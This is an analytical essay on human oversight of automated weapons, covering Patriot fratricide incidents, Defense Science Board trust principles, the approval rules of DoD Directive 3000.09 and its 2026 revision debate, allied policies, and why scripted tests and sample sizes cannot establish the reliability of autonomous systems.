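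A more reliable machine can be safer even if its crew becomes worse at catching errors, but only if the machine's errors fall by enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its crew catches 80, leaving 20. If engineers cut the errors to 10 and the crew, now bored, catches only two, eight get through. If they cut the errors only to 25 and the crew catches three, 22 get through, more than before. A buyer would have to measure how many errors get past the crew, because testing the machine by itself would show an improvement in both cases.

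Hawley calls the range between manual control and fully reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground". A machine in this range still needs someone to step in at critical moments, but it works well enough that the person is unlikely to be ready.

Much of the evidence comes from aviation and from laboratory research on monitoring. Zacharias listed studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found that pilots reported the same or a higher workload with automation in critical phases of flight, that switching on automation when people were already busy made them busier, and that monitoring felt like hard work. These findings undermine the idea that a supervisor is resting and ready to act. But they are about workload, and do not by themselves prove that awareness falls steadily as automation becomes more reliable.

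Some researchers also question how well laboratory results carry over to real control rooms. In a reply to Kaber, another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models which predict performance from the type and level of automation may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They wanted researchers to move away from "constrained artificial situations". Their criticism weakens precise predictions of how much awareness operators will lose with a given design. It has less effect on the basic claim that people take over badly from automation, because that claim also rests on accidents in service.

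The Air Force study recommended automating only some tasks. According to the study, people stay more aware when software gathers information or carries out an action than when it generates options or chooses among them. People also treat a software recommendation as one more piece of evidence, which takes time to weigh, and a bad recommendation makes them more likely to make a mistake. The study found better results when people decide first and the software then looks for flaws in the decision. With the Patriot, for example, an operator might classify a track as a missile before the computer points out that its speed is wrong for one. This would be of little use against a large salvo, because nobody could judge every track in time.

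### What the 2016 study asked of designers

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study called the out-of-the-loop problem a major one throughout the history of automation. The study lists six barriers to trust between people and autonomous systems, including differences in how they sense and reason, which can lead them to different conclusions about the same scene. A machine may also fail to detect that its battery is low, that someone is sending it false satellite signals or that conditions are outside what its designers expected. It may have a different goal from its operator, as when an airline crew tries to land while the autopilot tries to climb away. Interfaces such as a mouse and menus may be too slow in an emergency. If the machine learns, its behaviour will change in ways its original tests did not cover.

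The remaining barrier was the lack of four properties: observability, predictability, directability and auditability. The Board defined these in general terms, but each can become something that an engineer could build into a missile battery:

| Property | What the Board wanted | A possible feature in a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The machine makes relevant information available to its human and machine teammates | Beside each hostile icon, the display lists the reasons for the classification and any missing information, such as IFF codes that the crew has not loaded |
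| Predictable | The machine gives signs of what it is about to do | Before an officer returns a launcher to ready, a warning names the target that it will fire at and the time left |
| Directable | People or other machines can correct or stop an action in time | An operator can block fire at one track without turning off the defence against all the others |
| Auditable | The machine keeps a permanent, understandable record of the reasoning behind its actions | A tamper-proof log stores the tracks, the classifications, what the screen displayed and every command |

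The predictability feature directly addresses what happened on 2 April. The directability feature addresses Hawley's complaint that the Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. An audit log might have supplied the data that the Board's own investigators lacked in 2004.

Engineers can write a warning about launchers for any system that follows fixed rules. The Board also asked for an understandable record of the system's reasoning, but this is much harder to produce when the classifier is a deep neural network, because a log of its inputs and outputs does not explain why it misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

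Directability also has a drawback, because people need a communications link to stop a distant machine, and the Air Force study warned that an enemy can attack such links. The Board also mentioned that some systems might be designed to take control from a person, for example to protect people's safety or because the person's instructions contradict each other. A designer would then have to decide whether the person's or the system's intervention takes priority, and the four properties do not settle that.

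The study proposed ways to help operators learn what to expect from a machine. Each machine could come with a record of its training and experience, much as a soldier has a rank and a service history. People and machines could also rehearse missions together. The Board wanted "red teams", independent groups that think like an enemy, to look for weaknesses at every stage of development.

The Defense Innovation Board addressed similar issues in 2019, when it proposed five ethical principles for military AI. Four call for AI to be responsible (people use judgment and stay accountable), equitable (developers avoid unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the technology and can audit how it was made) and reliable (it has a defined use and testers check it for that use). The fifth, "governable", is closest to directability. It calls for systems that can detect and avoid unintended harm or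 disruption, and for "human or automated" means of switching off any that show unintended escalatory or other behaviour.

When the department adopted the principles in February 2020, it kept the requirement for a way to disengage or deactivate a system but removed the words "human or automated", so the adopted text does not specify whether a person or a monitoring program should operate the switch. The department also removed the reference to escalation and changed "harm or disruption" to "consequences". The adopted version therefore covers every kind of unintended behaviour but no longer mentions the danger that a machine might make a conflict worse. In either version, a switch is useful only if someone or something notices the problem in time, which the Patriot crews had failed to do.

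### Oversight in the loop and on the loop

In the Defense Science Board's 2016 comparison, a person in the loop refuses actions outside a machine's design limits or intended situation, while a person on the loop can allow some of them.

Suppose a patrol drone designed to search roads detects a boat leaving a riverbank. With a human in the loop, the drone would need the operator's permission to follow the boat, and the operator would refuse because the drone is not designed to follow boats. With a human on the loop, the operator could let the drone try to follow it. The Board presented this as an advantage of on-the-loop oversight.

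But it also makes the operator's job harder, because the operator has to decide whether a machine will work in conditions that nobody designed it for, perhaps after hours in which it needed no help. Research on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that this is when people are least prepared. The Board's other proposals, especially displays that show when a machine is close to its limits, would have to work well before an operator could use this freedom safely.

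Having a person in the loop does not guarantee effective control either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to launch, but it had one minute to decide, was shown an incorrect symbol and had been trained in a way that encouraged it to shoot. Hawley wrote that nobody had clearly defined the US military's requirement for "positive human control" of air and missile defences, and that officials confidently claimed to meet it even when it meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

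### Why the aim is calibrated trust

If the Patriot crews had trusted their system less, the two aircraft might have survived, but Iraqi missiles might have got through. The Air Force study describes trust as a scale from resistance to complacency and asks operators to find the right level for each task and situation, which it calls informed trust. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study called this appropriate calibration and warned that both over-trust and under-trust would cause people to misuse autonomous systems.

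Hawley's example of under-trust was an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, in which operators who insist on checking every step can slow the system until it fails to stop the missiles. The same crew might therefore need to let the system run with little intervention during a large missile attack, but check its output closely on a quiet night with hundreds of friendly aircraft in the air. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would be wrong in one of these situations.

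Operators' trust in a machine is hard to calibrate because it depends on more than the machine's record. According to the Air Force study, it also depends on how busy the operators are, how well they think they can do the task themselves and how recently the machine failed. They lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, even though a single failure may be a poor guide to how the machine will perform in different conditions.

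Hawley thought crews could learn how far to trust the machine only through experience, including hard cases in which it is wrong. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and Hawley complained that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

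### When distrust is justified

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study treats trust as something the department must build so that it can use more autonomy. Critics can object that a system should work well enough before the department tries to increase trust in it. The Patriot crews, for example, did not need more trust in their software. Distrust is correct when a system does not work well enough, and a programme to increase trust would remove a useful safeguard.

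Some of the study's language supports the objection. The Board worried that a loss of public confidence could derail "an otherwise desirable move toward autonomous systems", though sceptics dispute that the move is desirable. It said that prominent scientists who had warned about AI and autonomous weapons were trying to spread "the notion of dire consequences", and then turned to the danger of a public backlash against non-lethal systems. That passage is more about reassuring the public than about whether the scientists were right.

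Elsewhere, the Board answered the objection fairly well. It distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which designers have to build in through competence, reliability and integrity. It wanted users to be able to tell when a machine was leaving the conditions it could handle. It also wrote that a decision to deploy a system must rest on trust that the system will be effective and that using it will not lead to "high-regret, unintended consequences". A commander who followed this advice would refuse to use a system without good grounds for that trust.

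The reply works better for individual operators than for the department as a whole. The Board gave operators a reason to doubt a machine operating outside its limits. But it also told the department to accelerate its use of autonomy, and it set no level of performance below which the department should stop. Hawley thought the Board's 2012 report and *Autonomous Horizons* were generally very good, but that both tended to play down how hard it is for people to supervise such systems in practice. He feared that policy makers would expect too much too soon, as he believed they had with the Patriot.

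His own evidence gives sceptics good reason for caution. He reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, particularly when something unexpected happened that operators had not seen in training. A crew that knew those results would be right to distrust the system in unusual situations until new tests gave them reason to trust it.

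## The rules on human judgment and who approves a weapon

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows the armed forces to build weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Before fielding these weapons, the forces must test them and, in many cases, get approval from senior officials twice. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed the current one on 25 January 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack.

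### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by what a person still has to do after someone has switched them on. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can do almost everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, timing the shot and steering itself to impact. An autonomous weapon can also select the target. The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which puts the operator on the loop.

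Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against the six tanks on a certain ridge is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it selects which of the six to hit. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to find and hit any tank of a given model.

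Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can see what is in the seeker's view. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target will be in view. A weapon's category therefore depends partly on how people plan to use it, so two identical missiles can be classified differently.

The directive leaves out mines altogether, although a mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon rather well.

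### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it uses "judgment" where many campaigners would prefer "control".

A commander might study a stretch of desert, conclude that the only radars there belong to the enemy, and release a weapon that will search for them for an hour. She would have exercised judgment over the use of force, but she would not see the target before the weapon struck it and might be unable to call the weapon back. Officials must decide whether she exercised enough judgment, and the text offers little guidance.

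Leaving the phrase open is defensible. American diplomats have argued in UN talks on autonomous weapons that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. A crew facing a salvo of missiles, for example, has no time to judge each one. But the open wording also means that nobody can tell from the text when a design falls short. Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

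Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Its displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Trained operators must have a clear procedure for turning functions on and off. A tester can check each of these requirements, but no test could establish that a level of judgment is appropriate.

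### What the services must test

The services must test every weapon that the directive covers, whether or not it needs senior approval and however they buy it. Engineers verify and validate the hardware and software. Testers then run realistic developmental and operational tests, including checks for behaviour that nobody designed or expected. The weapon must withstand cyberattacks and an enemy who adapts to it. If it contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

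After a weapon's first operational test, the services must test later changes to make sure that these changes have not weakened critical safety features. Some changes may require repeating operational tests on the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

The Department of Defense directive instructs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains none. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive leaves the most important number, the acceptable level of unintended attacks, for others to set. It is also unclear whether testers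 could measure that level for a machine that may face endless different situations.

### Who signs

A non-exempt autonomous weapon needs three approvals before formal development and three more before fielding. Formal development begins, roughly, when a programme commits to a particular design. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations, even if the service still calls it a prototype.

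| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual displays, doctrine and training have shown that they can exercise it |
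| Risk | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of danger to people and things that are not targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Tests | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review of the weapon |

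A weapon can receive its first approval before anyone knows whether it works, because the first review mostly covers plans. Results are mostly covered in the second review.

All four officials belong to the department that wants the weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the buyers, oversees the standards for operational tests and has a representative on the working group that supports the reviews, but does not sign approvals. The department's general counsel helps with the legal review but does not sign approvals either.

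Any of the four signers can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it. A waiver covers only the senior review, and other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality reviewed.

Outsiders have almost no way to check how the process works in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

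### Two weapons on the flowchart

The directive's flowchart contains these questions, and a yes to any one of them lets a weapon skip senior review:

- Is the weapon only semi-autonomous, or close enough to one that has already passed a senior review?
- Does it defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at equipment, with an operator who can stop it?
- Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment and with an operator who can stop it?
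- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

A warship's self-defence gun, such as the Phalanx that many US Navy ships carry, is an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode. Its radar finds an incoming missile, its computer classifies the missile as a threat and the gun fires, all within seconds. It easily qualifies for the exemption because a sailor at a console can stop it, its targets are missiles and it defends a ship with a crew. The Navy can therefore buy the gun under its ordinary rules, but it should record why it thinks the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

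The gun would still be exempt under the third question if the ship had no crew. It would lose the exemption if designers removed the sailor's ability to stop it, or if a commander wanted it to pick out and shoot people on a beach. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in that way without specific approval.

The Patriot in automatic mode appears to be exempt for the same reasons as the gun. It has an operator who can intervene, it defends bases, and it fires at equipment, which on an ordinary reading includes crewed aircraft. So the directive does not require senior review for the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The drafters exempted such defences because they must be fast and the forces had used them for decades. But the exemption relies on operators intervening in time when they are able to, and people often fail to do so.

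A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose its software recognises one model of truck-mounted air-defence radar, and its operators send it to search a box 20 kilometres across for 40 minutes and destroy any such radar it finds. The weapon is autonomous because its operators have chosen only a model of radar, not a particular radar or a specific group of them. It is also lethal and is not being used for defence, so unless an earlier approval covers it, it does not qualify for any exemption from senior review.

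Its developers therefore need the first three approvals. They must show that the munition is designed to stay within its box and its 40-minute limit, and that they have allowed for the danger to civilian vehicles such as a truck with a satellite dish on its roof. Later, once they have test results and trained crews, they need the second three approvals. If all the signers agree, the service may field a weapon that kills without anyone seeing the target first. If engineers then train it to recognise fuel trucks as well, the change to the target set will probably be large enough to restart the whole process.

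If a munition with the same airframe instead sends video to an operator, who marks one radar before the munition dives, it is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. If its maker leaves the hunting mode in the software for later use, the weapon does need the review, because the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. A maker could also remove the mode and restore it with an update after the service has bought the weapon. The update would need its own senior review, but would get one only if somebody recognised what it did and submitted it.

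### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department said the 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, in a statement carried by ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It said it updated the directive because of advances in technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, wanted clearer language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the policy in the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023).

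The text grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense noted in another article that the additions included the 2020 ethical principles, the flowchart and the working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman in the approval process. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new, and it will cover more weapons as the services buy more drones.

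Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. He was probably right, though the working group did this mainly by reducing uncertainty. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the group was a clearing house for people who want to know whether their system would need a review. A programme manager who cannot find out may drop the idea, and the Defense Science Board had complained about this sort of timidity in 2012.

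### The update that Trump ordered

President Donald Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and either a person in the loop or a person on the loop would meet that definition.

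Searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no published update. The department may have finished one and withheld it, but both earlier versions are public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the department's plans for a new drone headquarters in some detail but doesn't mention a new directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

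In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would turn the directive's review process into law. The draft includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, which Kelly introduced on 4 June as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). According to Liang, the committee's text would require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, a fail-safe return to manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

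NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objected that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. The objection is fair, since the bill lists controls for engineers to build but not how much commanders should decide for themselves. The bill is still an improvement, because inspectors could check whether a weapon has a stop control and keeps records. Liang considered the bill's prospects uncertain, and the House committee's shorter version leaves more to the Pentagon.

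### Software that picks targets for people

A computer program that draws up a list of targets for a staff officer is not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a wider definition. It argues that the directive's test is who selects and attacks the target, and that software directing a fleet of drones will soon do both, even though the drones carry the explosives. It would therefore have the definition cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not the software is inside a munition.

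Software that both chooses the targets and orders the drones to strike already fits the directive's wording fairly well, so the change would mostly remove doubt there. Software that only recommends is a harder case. A person formally makes each decision, but the Air Force's research on automation found that a bad recommendation makes people more likely to err. The CSIS paper would partly cover this case, because it would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that phrase might also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three senior officials cannot review every program in the armed forces.

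The House committee chose a narrower extension, with a bill that would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

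### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It did not announce the revision, and the document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

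The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future, so both can be accurate. But "critical operational decisions" is vague. In automatic mode, a Phalanx or a Patriot selects and fires at targets without waiting for human approval, so the statement is true only if these older systems do not count as AI or their shots do not count as critical decisions.

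Another official went further and told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator, and it explains how to get one approved. The department could use the update to require a person in the loop for every attack, but then the Navy's guns could no longer fire automatically.

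Liang recounts that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

### What the allies' advisers recommended

Reviews in France and the Netherlands used stricter language than the American directive. In April 2021 the French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion that distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own rules of operation and attack without a commander first assessing the situation. The committee wanted France to give up such weapons because they would break the chain of command and could not be relied on to comply with the law of war. It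 accepted partially autonomous weapons, which may even identify and attack targets if a commander delegates those tasks to them within limits of time and space and with technical safeguards.

The radar-hunting munition would probably count as partially autonomous in France. A commander has assessed the area and set the box, the 40 minutes and the type of target, and the munition cannot change those orders. In the United States the same munition is an autonomous weapon and needs six approvals. The French committee's prohibition covers weapons that ignore their orders, which hardly any army would want. Its conditions for partial autonomy matter more in practice, above all the requirement that a commander assess the situation and not delegate this to the machine.

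Two Dutch advisory councils, one on international affairs and the other on international law, made "meaningful human control" the standard in their joint 2015 report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. People could exercise this control when they choose the target type, study the area, pick the weapon and decide to launch it, and did not have to approve each shot. On that view, a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may still be under meaningful human control, as an artillery shell is. The councils opposed a moratorium in 2015, but in a second report in 2021 they favoured an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which lack such control, and regulation of partially autonomous ones.

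The Dutch version of "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" can both be satisfied before launch, although the Dutch phrase sounds more demanding. It does set a minimum, because an official has to show that somebody's control was meaningful. The American phrase has no such requirement, so an "appropriate" level could in principle be very low.

The British defence ministry's policy is that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. For years this committed the ministry to little, because its 2017 doctrine called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand a commander's higher intent, and no such machine existed. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised that definition for differing from those of other governments. The ministry's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate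 human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement can mean supervising a weapon as it works or setting its limits beforehand, so the British position is now close to the American one. JSP 936, the ministry's later rules on dependable AI, adds detail on how teams must justify a system.

### Whether proper testing is enough

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of March 2021. It said commanders can use these weapons lawfully if a person authorises their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. It judged that the department's existing procedures, including Directive 3000.09, could ensure this. It also thought a treaty would add little because Russia and China would probably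 not comply with it.

The argument is sound within limits, but it depends on what "properly" means. The procedures specify who must review the test results and when, but not how good the results must be, so a signer in a hurry can follow every step and still approve a weapon on weak evidence. The Commission also recommended that the department adapt its testing to AI, which is hard to reconcile with full confidence in the procedures as they stood.

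The department's capacity for testing has shrunk in important areas since 2021. The office that oversees operational tests was cut in 2025, and the latest budget request would reduce its funds by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate's bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. Three of the ten officials who answered its survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon under senior review. The sample is small, some projects were at an early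 stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, so the answers do not prove that any weapon was fielded without meeting this condition. But they suggest that the people who have to carry out a written requirement may not know about it.

The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026 and the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. Signers must therefore check weapons against an unfinished plan.

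Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to the directive because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders had a strong interest in the Patriot working too, yet Hawley reported that the mistakes of 2003 recurred in later tests. The tests exposed the problem, but no rule required anyone to keep the system out of automatic mode until it passed, and the directive still has no such rule.

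Better tests would not answer the French committee's objection either. Even if they showed that a fully autonomous weapon hits the wrong target less often than a trained crew does, the committee could accept the results and still reject the weapon, because a commander must not hand over the duty to assess the situation. The Commission would reply that the commander who authorised the weapon has already fulfilled that duty. How convincing this is depends on how much can change between the order and the strike. Very little can change in the seconds a ship's gun needs, but much more can change in the 40 minutes a munition spends over a road with civilian traffic.

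## Why scripted tests do not settle how an autonomous system will behave

A traditional weapons test follows a script. To test a guided bomb, a crew might drop it from 20,000 feet at a target whose exact position the testers know, and instruments measure how far from the target it lands. The crew repeats the drop, then changes the height or speed, and analysts compare the results with the specification. The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that this method would not work for machines that choose their own actions. If the board was right, the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires may rest on weak evidence.

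The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study requested by the US Air Force, says the service would be far less capable and safe without its 75 years of disciplined testing. The study's chapter on current practice in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, describes a strict sequence. A system that fails its developmental tests goes back to the engineers. If it passes, it moves on to operational tests, and failure there sends it back to developmental testing. Once a system can perform all its missions, the Air Force declares it fully operational and testing ends. The chapter concludes that this process fails for AI because it was not designed for such software.

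Testers can learn a lot about a bomb from a few scripted drops because its behaviour depends on a few things, such as height, speed and wind, and changes smoothly with them. If a bomb lands within five metres of its target when dropped from 15,000 and 25,000 feet, it will very probably do so from 20,000. Testers often cannot use results in this way to predict how an autonomous system will behave in conditions between those they tested.

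### Decisions that nobody scripted

Suppose the Army is testing an uncrewed truck that must carry ammunition ten kilometres to an outpost. Its designers have set a maximum speed and marked the areas it must not enter, but within those limits it picks its own route. On the first run it takes the road, but on the second a cart blocks the road and the truck goes through an orchard, so the testers cannot repeat the first run as they meant to. The Defense Science Board called such choices "non-scripted, but bounded", and considered them particularly hard for testers used to a full script.

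The truck could also have waited 20 minutes for the cart to move, and a sensible officer might have accepted either choice. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted testers to judge whether a system achieves its mission and to leave it free to do so in different ways. That is easiest where the results are simple to score. The Board's 2016 study gave the example of software that plans deliveries, where several plans may fill the same order and experts can readily compare them. The truck's choice is harder to score because someone has to weigh a late delivery against the danger to people in the orchard.

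Judging a system only by whether it completes its mission can also reward luck. A truck may arrive on time after crossing a bridge too weak for its load, if the bridge happens to hold. The 2012 task force wanted testers to collect enough data to check the system's decisions as well, including the picture of its surroundings, or "world model", that its software builds from cameras and other sensors. A truck that mistakes a shadow for a ditch and steers round it may still arrive on time, but in different light the same weakness might cause it to miss a real ditch.

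To find this error, testers need a record of what the truck perceived and a separate record of what was there. The Board asked for instruments inside the machine that would not disturb its behaviour, and for position tracking that works when satellite navigation fails.

Testing is also harder because other machines and people react to the system. Two trucks that each passed every test alone might meet at a narrow bridge and wait for each other indefinitely. Drivers who learn that the trucks always give way may start pulling out in front of them. In its 2016 study, the Board warned that even machines that do not learn can show "emergent" behaviour as a group. Testers have to show that the group coordinates as intended and that nobody can provoke it into harmful behaviour.

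People who work with the machine are also part of the test. The 2012 task force found that testers had limited ways to measure the information a person and a machine exchange and how much it affects their decisions, especially when the link is slow or broken.

The task force's main remedy was a model that predicts what the system will do and how uncertain the prediction is. Its example was Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which gave its best answer, the basis for it and its level of confidence. Predicting an autonomous system's behaviour is harder than this comparison suggests, because Watson estimated its confidence in its own answers to questions with known answers, while a test team would need to predict another program's choices in surroundings that keep changing. The task force did not explain how to build a model that could do this.

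### How many runs would be enough

An official from the Pentagon's operational test office asked the National Academies committee, "How much testing is enough?" and admitted that the office had no proven test designs for AI. Statistics can give a minimum number of runs for the simplest case, in which each run either succeeds or fails and the testers allow no failures.

Let R be the reliability that the testers want to demonstrate, meaning the share of runs that succeed, and let C be the confidence they want. If the true reliability were only R, the chance of n successes in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The testers want that chance to be no more than 1 − C, so that a perfect score is unlikely to come from a system that is no better than R. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

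n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the testers round the answer up. At 95% confidence, the results are:

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failures this allows in service | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each extra nine in the reliability target, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of test runs needed by about ten. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, the 299 runs needed for 99% rise to 473. According to the National Academies, the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies just over 1,900 test missions a year for all its aircraft and equipment. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability for a single system would take all of the wing's missions for about a year and a half.

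For some weapons, 99.9% reliability would be far too low. In 2003, the Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 coalition sorties. To show with 95% confidence that a new version had a lower rate, testers would need about 61,400 friendly flights without a mistaken attack, about 50% more than the coalition flew in the war.

The formula also needs a value for R. Directive 3000.09 does not give one, so a programme must get it elsewhere before it can work out how much to test.

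### Too many combinations

Suppose that ten conditions affect the ammunition truck, including light, dust, slope and traffic, and that each has three settings, such as bright, dim and dark for light. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten runs a day, every day, testing each combination once would take more than 16 years. Testing each one 299 times would take over 17 million runs.

Testers do not try every combination of conditions, but choose runs that cover the conditions efficiently. For the ten conditions here, 27 well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of settings. This works well if each condition has a steady effect, alone or together with one other. But a vision system may fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet, the truck is fully loaded and another vehicle is close ahead. Any four conditions, at three settings each, can combine in 81 ways, and 27 runs can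 include at most a third of them.

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, says that researchers do not properly understand the behaviour of many AI models when their data are noisy or corrupted, and that the models often fail abruptly and unexpectedly. According to the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, the behaviour of a system that learns also depends on the sequence of events it encounters. Ten events can occur in more than 3.6 million orders.

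Testers can also leave the choice of runs to chance. If they draw 299 runs at random from the conditions that the truck will meet in service, and all succeed, they can claim 99% reliability on average without having tried most of the combinations. But this claim depends on four assumptions:

- The runs are independent, so that one result does not make another more likely.
- The conditions occur as often in the tests as they will in service.
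- The system in service is the same as the one that the testers ran.
- The testers can tell a success from a failure.

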